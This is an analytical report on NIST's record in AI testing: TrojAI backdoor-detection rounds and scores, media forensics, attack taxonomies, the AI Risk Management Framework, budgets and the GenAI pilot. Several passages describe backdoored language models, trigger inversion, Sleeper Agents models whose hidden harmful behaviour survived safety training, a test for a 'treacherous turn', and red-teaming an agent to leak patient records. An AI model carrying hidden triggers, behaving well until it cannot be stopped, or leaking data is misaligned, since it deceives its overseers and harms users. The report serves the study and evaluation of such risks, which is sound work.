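The program came to call weaknesses that nobody had planted "natural trojans". A detector lost points for finding one, because the answer key listed the model as clean. For a frontier tester, though, a dangerous behavior that nobody planted would be the most important finding.

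### Scoring the detectors

Each detector gave a probability that a model had a backdoor. NIST at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily:

penalty = −ln(probability that the detector gave to the right answer)

A detector that always assigns a 50% probability to a backdoor has an average penalty of 0.69. If the model is clean, assigning 90% gets a penalty of 2.3, and assigning 99.9% gets 6.9.

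Teams worked hard to adjust their probabilities to avoid the big penalties. Analysts at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, one of NIST's partners, found an extreme case in which the detector with the lowest cross-entropy in one round, 0.147, output only two probabilities, about 0 and 0.92. Another detector from the team that built it was better at telling clean models from sabotaged ones but had a worse cross-entropy, 0.244.

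The program later made the area under the curve (AUC) its main measure. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen model with a backdoor gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike the cost score in NIST's speaker tests, AUC doesn't require teams to commit to a threshold.

### From image classifiers to language models

The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up the model, without running it. Trigger inversion runs the model to search for an input that sets off the hidden behavior. Trigger inversion takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach, especially as the models grew.

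This table gives the best results for trigger inversion in selected rounds, except that the last row covers all detectors.

| Round | Type of model | Test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 100 | 0.91 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 360 | 0.92 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 185 | 0.93 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detectors | 120 | 0.99 |
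| February 2024 | Network traffic classifiers | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 1.00 |
| October 2024 | Language models tuned to follow instructions | 136 | Below 0.6 |

Four teams achieved the perfect score in April 2024, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but 12 models are too few to show that a detector rarely misses backdoors. If six of the models had backdoors and a detector caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39% by the 95% standard used for face recognition (0.61 to the sixth power is about 0.05).

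Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, another partner, then ran the four perfect detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably. Results varied widely, and the worst detector performed about as well as guessing. This weakness matters because an attacker may be able to try an unreliable trigger many times.

The rounds are hard to compare. Teams had 1,000 example models to learn from in June 2020 but 11 in October 2024, partly because the program wanted to encourage methods that work with little data. The tasks and models also changed, so the fall in scores has no single clear cause. NIST warned that leaderboard results "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality". Many early detectors did poorly when the testers ran them on models from other rounds, although one team's detectors became more general over time.

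In 2024 the program also tested ways of repairing a model. The main score, called fidelity, combines how much of the attack the repair removes with how much of the model's ability it preserves:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success rate removed) × (share of accuracy kept)

If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy falls from 60% to 54%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. One method scored at least 0.94 on image classifiers. In the language model round, the top entry on a late-2024 leaderboard scored 0.52, and the triggers in its repaired models still worked 66% of the time on average.

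The final report concludes that detection is feasible in many settings, but that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be sure the model is clean. It describes large language models as a "security crisis" and says they make traditional detection methods obsolete. The October 2024 results support this pessimism, though they come from fairly small models. Reese and colleagues say they know of no coordinated backdoor attack on a widely used AI system.

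### Altered images and video

NIST's work on media forensics began in 2015 as part of MediFor, a DARPA program on detecting manipulated images and video. NIST defined the tasks, built the test sets and scoring software, and worked with a separate team that collected the data. Professional editors produced about 100,000 altered images, using more than 100 kinds of manipulation.

The editors' work had to include a record of their changes. *User Guide for NIST Media Forensic Challenge (MFC) Datasets* (Guan, Delgado and colleagues, 2021) describes a journaling tool for recording edits, and reference masks that mark the altered parts of an image. With a mask, NIST could score whether a program had located the altered area as well as whether it had detected an alteration.

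The 2018 evaluation had five tasks and two challenges, according to NIST (2020). Some required teams to trace where the parts of an image came from. NIST planned to send out the test files on 4 April and release the images' decryption key a week later, presumably so that all the teams could start together. Submissions were due on 2 May and scores two weeks after that. As in the speech tests, the teams ran their own software and NIST relied on them to follow the rules.

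NIST later continued the work as the Open Media Forensics Challenge, which was free to enter but offered no funding. *Open Media Forensics Challenge* (Guan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that 56 participants registered for the 2020–2021 round, while 194 researchers received the data. The data was evidently useful to many people who didn't want to compete.

NIST (2022) reported at that year's workshop that by December the staff had generated new deepfake videos with face-swapping software and added a task on messages hidden inside images. The old Information Access Division organized the workshop, so its staff were already making synthetic media for tests when ChatGPT appeared. They later also tested detectors of AI-written text. But media forensics tests check whether an image is fake, which reveals little about the harm people could do by misusing the model that made it.

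### A vocabulary of attacks and a testbed

NIST's computer security staff also worked on these adversaries, issuing a first draft of a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2019. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers evasion (altering an input so that the model makes a mistake), poisoning (corrupting the training data) and attacks that extract private information, among others. It is meant to give later standards a "common language". A frontier tester can use it as a list of attacks to consider, but it doesn't show that its authors could carry them out against a well-defended model.

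The taxonomy also drew on outside expertise. Alina Oprea of Northeastern University worked with Apostol Vassilev of NIST's Computer Security Division on both the January 2024 and the 2025 editions. The 2025 edition added Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute as an author, and NIST says it updated and restructured the section on generative AI.

NIST's Dioptra software is closer to an actual test. It is a testbed for measuring how much an attack degrades a model. A user can run a model on clean data, apply an attack and run it again. If an image classifier is right 95% of the time on clean pictures and 40% of the time on altered ones, the attack has lowered its accuracy by 55 percentage points.

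The same procedure would work for attacks on a chatbot's safeguards, but testers would have to measure something other than accuracy. A successful attack may make the model answer a dangerous question correctly without reducing its accuracy. Testers would need to count how often that happens and judge how much the answers would help an attacker. Red teaming of chatbots, which NIST took up later, involves this kind of judgment.

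### How close TrojAI came to frontier testing

TrojAI is the best evidence so far that NIST's existing staff could learn to work with language models directly. NIST staff trained models for the April 2024 round, including the ones Carnegie Mellon used in its follow-up. AI companies were also interested in hidden backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Reese and colleagues discuss at length, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues gave language models hidden harmful behaviors and found that standard safety training did not remove them.

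The record on speed is mixed. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists seven rounds dated between June 2020 and May 2021, in which the program moved from images to text, a much faster pace than that of the speaker tests. But the first language model round came 14 months after Meta released LLaMA, the first model family to make such a round practical.

The work was also small in scale. The largest models had 9 billion parameters, and even after an upgrade the test server had only four graphics processors with 40 gigabytes of memory each. A trillion-parameter model would need about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. The testers also made or modified all the models themselves, so they never had to persuade a company to give them access.

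Trigger inversion resembles elicitation, since it searches for an input that brings out behavior the model doesn't normally show. A method invented at Purdue University for language models tries each word in the vocabulary as the start of a hidden response and checks whether the model continues it with unusual confidence. NIST's role was to score the method, so its staff learned what good detectors looked like without having to build the best ones.

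The searches also had a narrower target than elicitation does. Every backdoored model had a trigger that the testers had chosen and confirmed, so they knew when a detector had missed something. When a frontier tester finds no dangerous ability, there is no known answer to check the search against. Testers can still use planted behaviors to check a search method before relying on it for a real model.

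The test team once looked for misbehavior that nobody had planted. They tested whether a "treacherous turn", philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well until people can no longer stop it, would emerge from ordinary training in simple simulated worlds. It didn't, though they could easily train such behavior in. The work addressed a frontier safety question years before most governments were asking any, but it was a side project.

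Much of the expertise came from outside NIST. IARPA chose the problem and paid for the work, and its contractors devised the detectors. Only about a third of the test-team authors on the final report were NIST staff, and the rest worked at the Johns Hopkins laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's institute and Sandia National Laboratories. On the strictest reading of the counterfactual, TrojAI shows that NIST could build and run the testing system but leaves open whether it could have designed the whole program alone. It is much better evidence for the generous reading, in which other agencies lend their experts. But IARPA ran TrojAI largely in public, so the program offers little evidence of how NIST would have handled classified knowledge of weapons.

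## The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's evaluations each measured one kind of system, such as speech recognizers or face matchers. Its AI Risk Management Framework, released on 26 January 2023, is voluntary advice for organizations that build or use AI of any kind. The framework contains no tests, but in it NIST asks organizations to do a lot of testing. It therefore shows how NIST thought other organizations should test AI.

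### How NIST drafted the framework

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the Information Technology Laboratory's AI program led the work. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) reports that the staff issued a formal request for information, published a concept paper and two drafts for public comment, held three workshops and met with many small groups.

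Use of the framework was voluntary, so NIST staff had to write a text that organizations with very different products would choose to adopt. In NIST's speech contests, by contrast, teams had to accept its rules to enter. At the launch, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said the framework would help organizations that had committed to AI principles "to convert those principles into practice", according to Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023).

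### Seven characteristics and four functions

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. A frontier model test provides only part of the information needed to estimate risk. If a model breaks into a simulated network in 30% of attempts, a government still needs to estimate how many people would use it to attack real networks, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do.

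The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. Explainable means that people can find out how the system works, and interpretable means that they can find out what its output means. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics. A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of its intended use, and reliable if it keeps working as required. The characteristics can conflict. When data are sparse, for example, protecting privacy can make a system less accurate, and the organization has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

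The advice itself has four parts, called functions. NIST breaks each one down into categories and subcategories, which describe outcomes an organization should achieve.

| Function | What the organization does | Example of an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility | It has a process for retiring AI systems safely |
| Map | Works out a system's purpose, users and possible harms | It has documented the limits of the system's knowledge |
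| Measure | Tests and monitors the system | It has evaluated the system's security |
| Manage | Decides how to respond to the risks | Someone is responsible for switching off a system that misbehaves |

Organizations can apply all of the subcategories or only some. But if an AI system poses catastrophic risks, NIST says its developer should safely stop developing and deploying it until the developer can manage the risks. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, so where no law or industry rule sets one, each organization has to define its own.

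### What the measure function asks for

For example, Measure 2.6, the safety subcategory in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), requires the organization to show that the system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance".

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. Under the map function, it identifies dangerous advice about doses as the main risk. It decides to tolerate one dangerous answer in 1,000. It collects 300 questions and has pharmacists check the chatbot's answers. Another subcategory calls for results from "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", so the questions should resemble what patients really ask, including spelling mistakes. The pharmacists find no dangerous answers, and the company documents the test and releases the chatbot.

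By the rule of three, no errors in 300 trials is consistent with an error rate of up to 1%, ten times the company's limit. The company would need about 3,000 questions without a dangerous answer to support its claim. A rival that tolerated one dangerous answer in 50 could support its claim with 150. The framework calls for "measures of uncertainty" alongside test results, so a careful reader would notice the problem. But it does not specify how many questions to ask, how confident the company should be, who should write the questions or what error rate is too high.

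Outside review is also optional. Measure 1.3 calls for assessors who were not the system's front-line developers, but they can be the company's own employees. A company can therefore follow the framework without the neutrality that is the main thing NIST offers in its own tests. Under Measure 1.1, organizations are to start with the most significant risks and document those they will not or cannot measure. This encourages honesty, but a company could comply by recording that it had not measured a dangerous ability.

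NIST had good reasons for leaving so much open. The framework covers every industry, and a test for a medical chatbot would be useless for a program that screens loan applications. In early 2023 experts also disagreed about how to measure many of the risks, as NIST acknowledged. NIST warned that people can game or oversimplify measurements, and it left the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. These reasons are weaker for frontier models, because a handful of companies make them and the models have similar abilities, which makes a common test much more practical.

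The framework's safety metrics cover reliability, robustness, monitoring and how quickly people respond to failures. A model that gives accurate instructions for making a nerve agent has not failed in this sense, because it has done what the user asked. NIST mentions deliberate misuse when it discusses resilience, but the framework, which came out two months after ChatGPT, was not organized around it.

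### The Generative AI Profile

NIST turned to generative AI directly in a companion document, which President Biden had requested in an executive order of October 2023. It published NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known as the Generative AI Profile, in July 2024. A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or setting. This one names twelve risks:

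- information or capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- confabulation, or false statements that a model makes with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and overly uniform output
- poor interactions between people and AI, such as excessive trust
- misinformation and disinformation
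- cyberattacks, both with AI and against it
- violations of intellectual property
- obscene or abusive content
- poorly vetted data, models and software from other suppliers

NIST summarized recent studies in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond what a search engine offered. It noted that making such weapons still required expertise and materials, and recommended monitoring both language models and specialized biological design tools. It deliberately left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. This omission is reasonable in advice to ordinary businesses, but frontier testers have to prepare for abilities the next model may have.

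The profile suggests actions for many of the framework's subcategories. One, which would fit well in a frontier company's safety policy, is for developers to write a test plan "before developing highly capable models" and check periodically for dangerous weapons and cyber capabilities. Another is for organizations to set minimum performance thresholds for approving a release, though the profile doesn't suggest any numbers.

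The actions give more detail for some risks than for others. For bias, NIST names three sets of test questions. One, Winogender Schemas, consists of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, so a tester can see whether changing "he" to "she" changes how a model interprets the sentence. NIST names no comparable test for weapons knowledge in the measurement actions. It recommends its Dioptra testbed for several risks, including this one, but suggests no weapons questions to run on it.

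Another action is for organizations to verify that a system "properly" handles requests for help with cyberattacks and weapons. A company could do this by sending the model a few hundred dangerous requests and counting how many it refuses. But refusals only show how well the safeguards work against those requests, not what the model could do without them. NIST does suggest regularly checking whether people can get around the safeguards. It also describes red teaming by experts, the general public and AI models, but mostly discusses who should take part and how to use the results.

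NIST credits eight staff members and guest researchers for the profile, along with a public working group that discussed governance, pre-release testing, content origin and incident disclosure. The profile's contact office was in the Information Technology Laboratory, so the work is fair evidence about existing staff. But the people who wrote the guidance were mostly not the ones who ran the tests. Of the eight, only Elham Tabassi is also credited above with NIST's speech, translation, search, face and backdoor tests.

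The public comments gave NIST knowledge it lacked. In June 2024, biosecurity specialists at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) commented on the draft's weapons category, then called "CBRN Information". NIST renamed it "CBRN Information or Capabilities" in the final version, though possibly not because of their comments. The new title covers systems that help design a weapon as well as chatbots that repeat textbook information.

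### Evidence of use and effect

Colorado in 2024 and Texas in 2025 passed AI laws offering some legal protection to companies that follow the framework or its generative AI profile. Such laws give companies a reason to adopt the framework and document that they did, but they aren't evidence that adopting it made AI systems safer.

The number of adopters would not settle this either. Organizations can choose which subcategories to apply, so a company that has rewritten a policy and one that tests every product can both say they use the framework. In 2023 NIST still planned to develop ways to evaluate the framework's effectiveness, according to Wiley Connect's *NIST Releases AI Risk Management Framework, Expected to Be a Critical Tool*. NIST had therefore published the framework before it could measure whether following it reduced harm.

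Researchers who compare risk frameworks tend to find NIST's broad but unspecific. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023) found that a 2022 draft of the framework covered every principle of responsible AI and every stage of development. But it classed the draft as "descriptive" and a European Commission expert group's assessment list as "procedural". *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) still listed the NIST framework as "guidance" and Microsoft's security assessment as a "risk matrix". Its authors had a reason to stress the framework's lack of specifics because they were promoting their own method, but NIST's text supports their description.

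An exercise in October 2024 tested how useful the profile was in practice. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes how Humane Intelligence and an undisclosed government partner brought red teamers to a cybersecurity conference. They chose them from the top 30 scorers in NIST's ARIA pilot, an attempt to apply the measure function. Two teams tried to make office software from four AI providers misbehave in six risk categories. They also had to judge how well the categories guided red teaming. The organizers had to add targets, scenarios and a testing interface, because a list of risks doesn't include them.

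### Revision and newer guidance on testing

In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to revise the framework. According to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This would affect passages such as a governance category on workforce diversity, but it would not make any of the measurements more specific. NIST's website still offered version 1.0 in 2026 and described it as under revision. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a new profile on AI in critical infrastructure.

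In March 2025, NIST began a "zero drafts" project, in which it writes a thorough first draft of a standard and gives it to the private committees that normally develop standards. That summer it released an outline of a draft standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) distinguishes terms that people often use interchangeably. Evaluation, the broadest term, means determining how far something meets stated criteria. Testing is a form of evaluation that uses a strictly specified, repeatable procedure to measure something. Verification checks whether a system meets its specifications, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of a particular use.

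These distinctions are useful for frontier models. The network break-in with a hidden string is a test in this sense. A chemist who questions a model freely and adjusts the questions after each answer is evaluating it but not testing it, and another chemist might reach a different conclusion. Validation hardly applies to a general-purpose model until someone chooses a use for it.

The outline also gives sound advice about measurement. It warns that examining only the model, and not the servers and software around it, does not measure the security of the whole system. It tells evaluators to report what they could not measure, and to expect results that are probabilistic and become outdated. But NIST chose not to prescribe methods, because it thought the field was "developing too rapidly" for technical standards.

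TechNet (2025), which represents technology companies, welcomed an "overarching framework", and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised NIST's commitment to voluntary standards. Progress was slow. Comments on the outline were due in September 2025. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards group and was one of the eight contributors to the Generative AI Profile, later wrote in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that the staff were still working on concrete text. At the end of July 2026, the NIST project page still linked only to an outline for testing, although a companion draft on documentation had come out that month. Once NIST submits the draft, it expects to have no more influence over the final standard than a typical contributor.

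In August 2026 NIST published a more practical draft. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a way for organizations to build their own assessments of AI systems, including language models and agents. A TEVV-Athlon consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. The draft includes a worked example and guidance on carrying out an assessment. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages:

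1. Articulate and organize. A hospital might want to know whether an AI agent that schedules appointments would leak patients' records.
2. Define and construct. The hospital decides what counts as a leak and builds a copy of its scheduling system with invented patients.
3. Apply and measure. Testers try to trick the agent into revealing records, and the hospital counts how often they succeed.
4. Synthesize and interrogate. The hospital decides what the results support and which kinds of attack it has not tried.

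Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, approves of the lack of a standard list of tests. He has seen organizations become good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He also highlights NIST's warning about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people make it a target. NIST learned the same lesson from translation systems that developers tuned for high BLEU scores.

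A frontier tester could work through the same four stages. The second would take most of the effort, because testers would have to build the simulated network or write the biology questions themselves.

### How much this prepared NIST for frontier testing

The case for counting the framework in NIST's favor rests mainly on access, the fifth capacity. By late 2023, NIST staff had spent more than two years discussing the framework with companies and other organizations that build or use AI. A company that had commented on two drafts and adopted the result would probably have agreed to talk with NIST. The comments from Johns Hopkins suggest that weapons specialists would have helped too. The staff could also work faster than their record on standards implies, since they finished the Generative AI Profile about nine months after Biden's order.

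But a company gives up very little by approving a document that lets it set its own limits. Letting government testers attack an unreleased model exposes trade secrets and could delay a launch. Companies' support for the framework is therefore weak evidence that they would have agreed to such tests. Some may have supported it because it was voluntary and specified so little.

The framework is vague because NIST wrote it for every industry at once, so it is nearly neutral evidence about NIST's skill at testing. The same laboratory had published exact test plans for speaker recognition, which set the scoring penalty for a miss and the assumed share of true matches. The vagueness would have become a practical problem soon after a company agreed to talk. The company would have asked which tests NIST planned to run on its model and what result would cause concern, and the framework contained no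 answer to either question.

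## NIST's money, staff and facilities when generative AI arrived

Even with a company's consent and a set of tests, NIST would have needed staff and computers to run them. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, a National Academies panel reviewed the Information Access Division, which ran the speech, translation, search and face tests. The panel found that the division's staff were excellent but had more work than they could handle.

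### What the 2021 review found

The panel ranked the face and fingerprint tests among the best in the world. It also said the group testing speech and translation had an excellent reputation for statistical rigor, which led other agencies to ask for its help. But the division received more requests than it could take on, and its groups were "spread thin". Other agencies paid for a large share of the work, so hiring permanent employees was risky.

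The division had one laboratory for sequestered data and one for sensitive biometric data. The panel recommended more space for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. That space would have helped with voice recordings, but weapons-related tests of AI models can require classified information. The panel also told the division to plan ahead for computing if it wanted to run more continuous tests with leaderboards.

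Some of the problems had little to do with money. The panel found that the division had a statement of purpose and a collection of projects, but no specific objectives to measure its success against. Its main audience was researchers who develop technology. Members of Congress and other policymakers were a secondary audience, and they often misinterpreted results written for specialists. Officials are the main audience for frontier testing because they have to decide what to do about a dangerous model.

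The panel urged the division to do more on bias, privacy and systems in which people and AI agents work together, but made no recommendations about dangerous AI capabilities.

### AI budgets and posts

NIST's exact spending on AI is hard to determine because its budget documents often combine AI with other subjects. The AI company Anthropic reviewed five years of these documents for a memo to Congress, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023). This table shows the company's findings by fiscal year (fiscal 2024 began in October 2023).

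| Fiscal year | Increase NIST requested for AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12 posts | Met in full |
| 2021 | $25 million and roughly 22 posts | Not fully met |
| 2022 | About $15 million | Partly met |
| 2023 | About $15 million | Partly met, with funding nearly flat |
| 2024 | About $5 million and 11 posts | Undecided at the time of the memo |

The AI Business article *Google-backed Anthropic Calls for More Public Funding for AI Standards* put NIST's AI budget for 2020 at $20 million. Anthropic said that 22 more positions would double NIST's AI staff, which implies about 22 AI positions in 2023. That figure probably leaves out many people who tested AI with other agencies' money.

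Anthropic's 2024 figures are especially rough. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Submission to Congress* (2023) requested $20 million and 43 posts for AI, quantum science, biotechnology and communications together. Anthropic's figures are almost exactly a quarter of those totals, so the company may simply have divided them by four.

Agencies plan their budgets long in advance, so the small request doesn't show that NIST underestimated generative AI. In June 2023, Szakal told NIST's advisers that planning had begun for fiscal 2025, then almost 16 months away (*NIST Budget Update*, 2023). On the same schedule, planning for fiscal 2024 would have started around June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

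### Pay and empty posts

The 2021 panel warned that government salaries were not competitive and that hiring would be particularly hard for this division. It suggested offering flexible hours, remote work and continuing education, but noted that many companies already let people work from home. Lynne Parker, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, also warned of a shortage of AI talent in government and, Lawfare reports, complained that private laboratories lure experts away with much higher wages.

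NIST's budget figures suggest that it had trouble filling posts across its laboratories. In 2022 its laboratory programs had 2,422 posts but only 2,164 full-time equivalents (one person working full time for a year counts as one). Part-time work and mid-year hiring may explain some of the difference, but as many as one post in ten may have been empty.

To speed up hiring, the Biden administration authorized agencies to use direct hiring for AI jobs, FedScoop reported. Direct hiring lets agencies skip some of the usual steps. That would have helped NIST recruit new graduates, but it would not have helped NIST match the salaries AI companies offered.

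### Leaks and power cuts

NIST's buildings made recruitment harder. According to the National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023), 63% of research facilities on the two main campuses failed the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition. Staff reported that building problems reduced their efficiency by 10% to 40%, most often by about 20%. The Boulder campus lost power about once a month.

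*Study Sounds Alarm on Decaying NIST Facilities* (Thomas, 2023) reports that a power failure destroyed a $6 million electron microscope. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had not worked in her office since November 2022 because the main administrative building in Maryland was "basically shut down". According to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation, the Washington Post reported in March 2024 that employees were also dealing with black mold, floods and unreliable internet.

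NIST's building problems matter less for AI tests than for most of its work. The worst losses involved delicate instruments that need steady temperature and humidity, whereas AI testers can rent computers elsewhere. But power cuts can ruin long runs on NIST's own servers, and the utility plant in Maryland could not supply backup power to laboratories. The same office looked after the buildings and the computer networks, which had their own repair backlog.

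### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic published a memo in April 2023, about six months before the government created the AI Safety Institute. It was probably the clearest proposal at the time for building on what NIST already had. Anthropic wanted Congress to give NIST's AI programs $15 million and 22 posts more than in fiscal 2023. That was about $10 million and 11 posts more than the increases NIST had already requested.

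In an accompanying post, *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), Anthropic argued that the government could not regulate AI sensibly unless it could measure what AI systems do. Language models can behave in ways their developers did not anticipate, and there were no agreed methods for finding such behavior. Anthropic called more money for NIST a "shovel ready" idea, at a time when others were calling for a new regulator or a pause in AI development. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told VentureBeat that the idea "doesn't require anything too wild".

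Anthropic proposed that NIST run a voluntary testbed for language models, with the Face Recognition Vendor Test as the main precedent. Developers could use it to look for risks before a release and compare their models with the best available. Anthropic expected competition on the results to improve the technology, as it had for face recognition. It also cited the AI Risk Management Framework and the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. The extra staff would also catalog existing AI tests, check whether they were scientifically valid and design new ones.

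Checking other people's tests would have suited NIST's staff very well. They had spent years studying when BLEU scores and relevance judgments could be trusted, and few AI laboratories had comparable experience. The budget also looks realistic. At about $680,000 per post, compared with roughly $300,000 across NIST's laboratory programs in 2023, it probably left a lot of money for computing.

The analogy with face recognition is weaker for dangerous abilities, because developers gain nothing from a high score on them. Anthropic did not mention weapons or cyberattacks in the memo, or explain who would do the elicitation. It presumably expected to enter its own models, so the proposal is modest evidence that at least one frontier company would have cooperated with the old division, even if only on voluntary tests.

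### What Congress did

Congress settled NIST's 2024 budget in March of that year, 11 months after Anthropic's proposal. Szakal (2024), in *NIST Budget Update*, gives the main changes:

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST research | $890 million | $857 million |
| Maintenance and repair of NIST buildings | $130 million | $88 million |
| Outside projects chosen by members of Congress, paid from the research account | $62.5 million | $222.8 million |

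The AI Safety Institute could receive up to $10 million, but this came out of NIST's reduced research budget, so it was a further cut for the rest of the agency. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer called the $10 million a "strong down payment", according to VentureBeat's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million* (2024). The money was for the new institute, not the existing AI programs that Anthropic had wanted to expand.

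NIST had limited room to find the $15 million in its own research budget, even though the sum was less than 2% of the total. In line with instructions from Congress, it planned to keep 16 other subjects at their 2023 funding levels, including graphene and pyrrhotite, a mineral that can make concrete crumble. *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (Axios, 2024) cites sources who said NIST would struggle to carry out all its assignments.

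NIST had a similar problem with the testing powers it received in 2021 and 2022. Congress can authorize an activity without funding it, and in June 2023 Szakal had noted growing discussion of such unfunded activities. The administration did ask for an increase of $47.7 million in its next budget for AI research, standards and testing, including money for the institute.

### The December 2023 letter

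NIST looked for outside help while it waited for a budget. On 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden's executive order on AI, it told staff of the House Science Committee that it planned to give AI safety research grants to two groups. A committee spokesperson said there was no sign of a competition for the money. Two people told Politico that one of the groups was the think tank RAND (*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, 2023).

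On 14 December, six members of the committee from both parties wrote to NIST, objecting to the lack of openness and competition and questioning the quality of the research. They wrote that AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy" and disagree about basic definitions. They cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of causes linked to effective altruism. Critics of that movement say it exaggerates the risk of an AI catastrophe.

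A NIST spokesperson told Politico that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions, but would not say whether NIST had told the committee about RAND. On 19 December, NIST asked the public for advice on evaluating and red teaming AI models. According to a WIRED story reposted by AIPressRoom, it was unclear whether the letter had prompted the request.

The letter partly supports relying on existing staff. The lawmakers wanted the open methods and scientific standards that NIST's own tests were known for, and they would have trusted the old division more than RAND at the start. But the division would have faced the same immature science. NIST's plan to fund outside groups within days of the order also suggests that its leaders did not think they had all the expertise they needed, although grants may have looked faster than hiring. By March 2026, NIST's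 center had agreements with RAND and other organizations covering access to private benchmarks and data.

### What more money could have fixed

Computing was the easiest shortage to fix. The TrojAI server's four graphics processors were too few for the largest models, but NIST could have rented more. To test models that run only on their developers' machines, NIST mainly needed ordinary computers and an agreement with the company. But government purchasing takes time. NIST's outside advisers complained in 2020 about "inefficient federal procurement processes", and in March 2026 NIST still listed securing the resources to run advanced AI among its tasks.

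More money could also have paid for new posts, especially if Congress had promised it for several years. The division could then have hired permanent staff without worrying about when another agency's program would end. But given the budget cycle and the existing vacancies, filling even 22 new posts would probably have taken a year or more.

Expertise was harder to buy. NIST could pay for training, and the Information Technology Laboratory already supported staff who took graduate courses. A statistician who had tested speech recognizers could have learned to write agent software, probably in months. Learning to tell whether a model had failed because of a poor prompt or because it lacked the ability would have taken longer. NIST could not match the salaries of people who already knew how to do this, and a larger budget would not have changed its pay rules. NIST needed other agencies' cooperation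 more than money to get weapons knowledge.

New staff could also be hard to keep. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) described reports that the Trump administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, targeting those still on probation, which typically lasts for an employee's first year at an agency. A plan to rebuild the old division through ordinary hiring would have been especially vulnerable to such cuts, because the newest employees would have been the ones learning frontier testing.

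The institute was still not established in law in mid-2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee had just approved a bill to do so and to authorize its funding.

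## NIST's generative AI pilot and its 2026 blind-data tests

In April 2024, the month after Congress cut NIST's research budget, the Information Access Division began testing generative AI. According to Akin Gump's *NIST Announces Establishment of NIST's GenAI Program* (2024), the new program, NIST GenAI, started on 29 April with a pilot study. Some teams entered systems that summarized news articles, while others entered detectors that tried to tell those summaries from human-written ones.

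The pilot is good evidence about NIST's existing staff. The team NIST (2024) introduced at a July webinar had six members, including a statistician and a social scientist. Its advisers included Mark Przybocki, the division's chief, and Ian Soboroff, who worked on the search tests.

### A summarization test from 2007

Each generator team received a set of topics with about 25 articles on each, and its system had to write summaries of up to 250 words. NIST almost certainly took this material from its 2007 summarization test. The instructions match NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* nearly word for word, and both tests had 45 topics with four human summaries each. A sample summary from the webinar describes governments' disputes with Amnesty International in the 1990s.

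A big advantage of old summaries was that nobody could have used ChatGPT to write them. NIST could not have been sure of that if it had hired writers in 2024. But NIST had shared its summarization data with researchers for years, so some of the detectors may have learned from the same human summaries. Only ten people wrote the 2007 summaries, and a detector that learned their habits might do badly on other people's writing.

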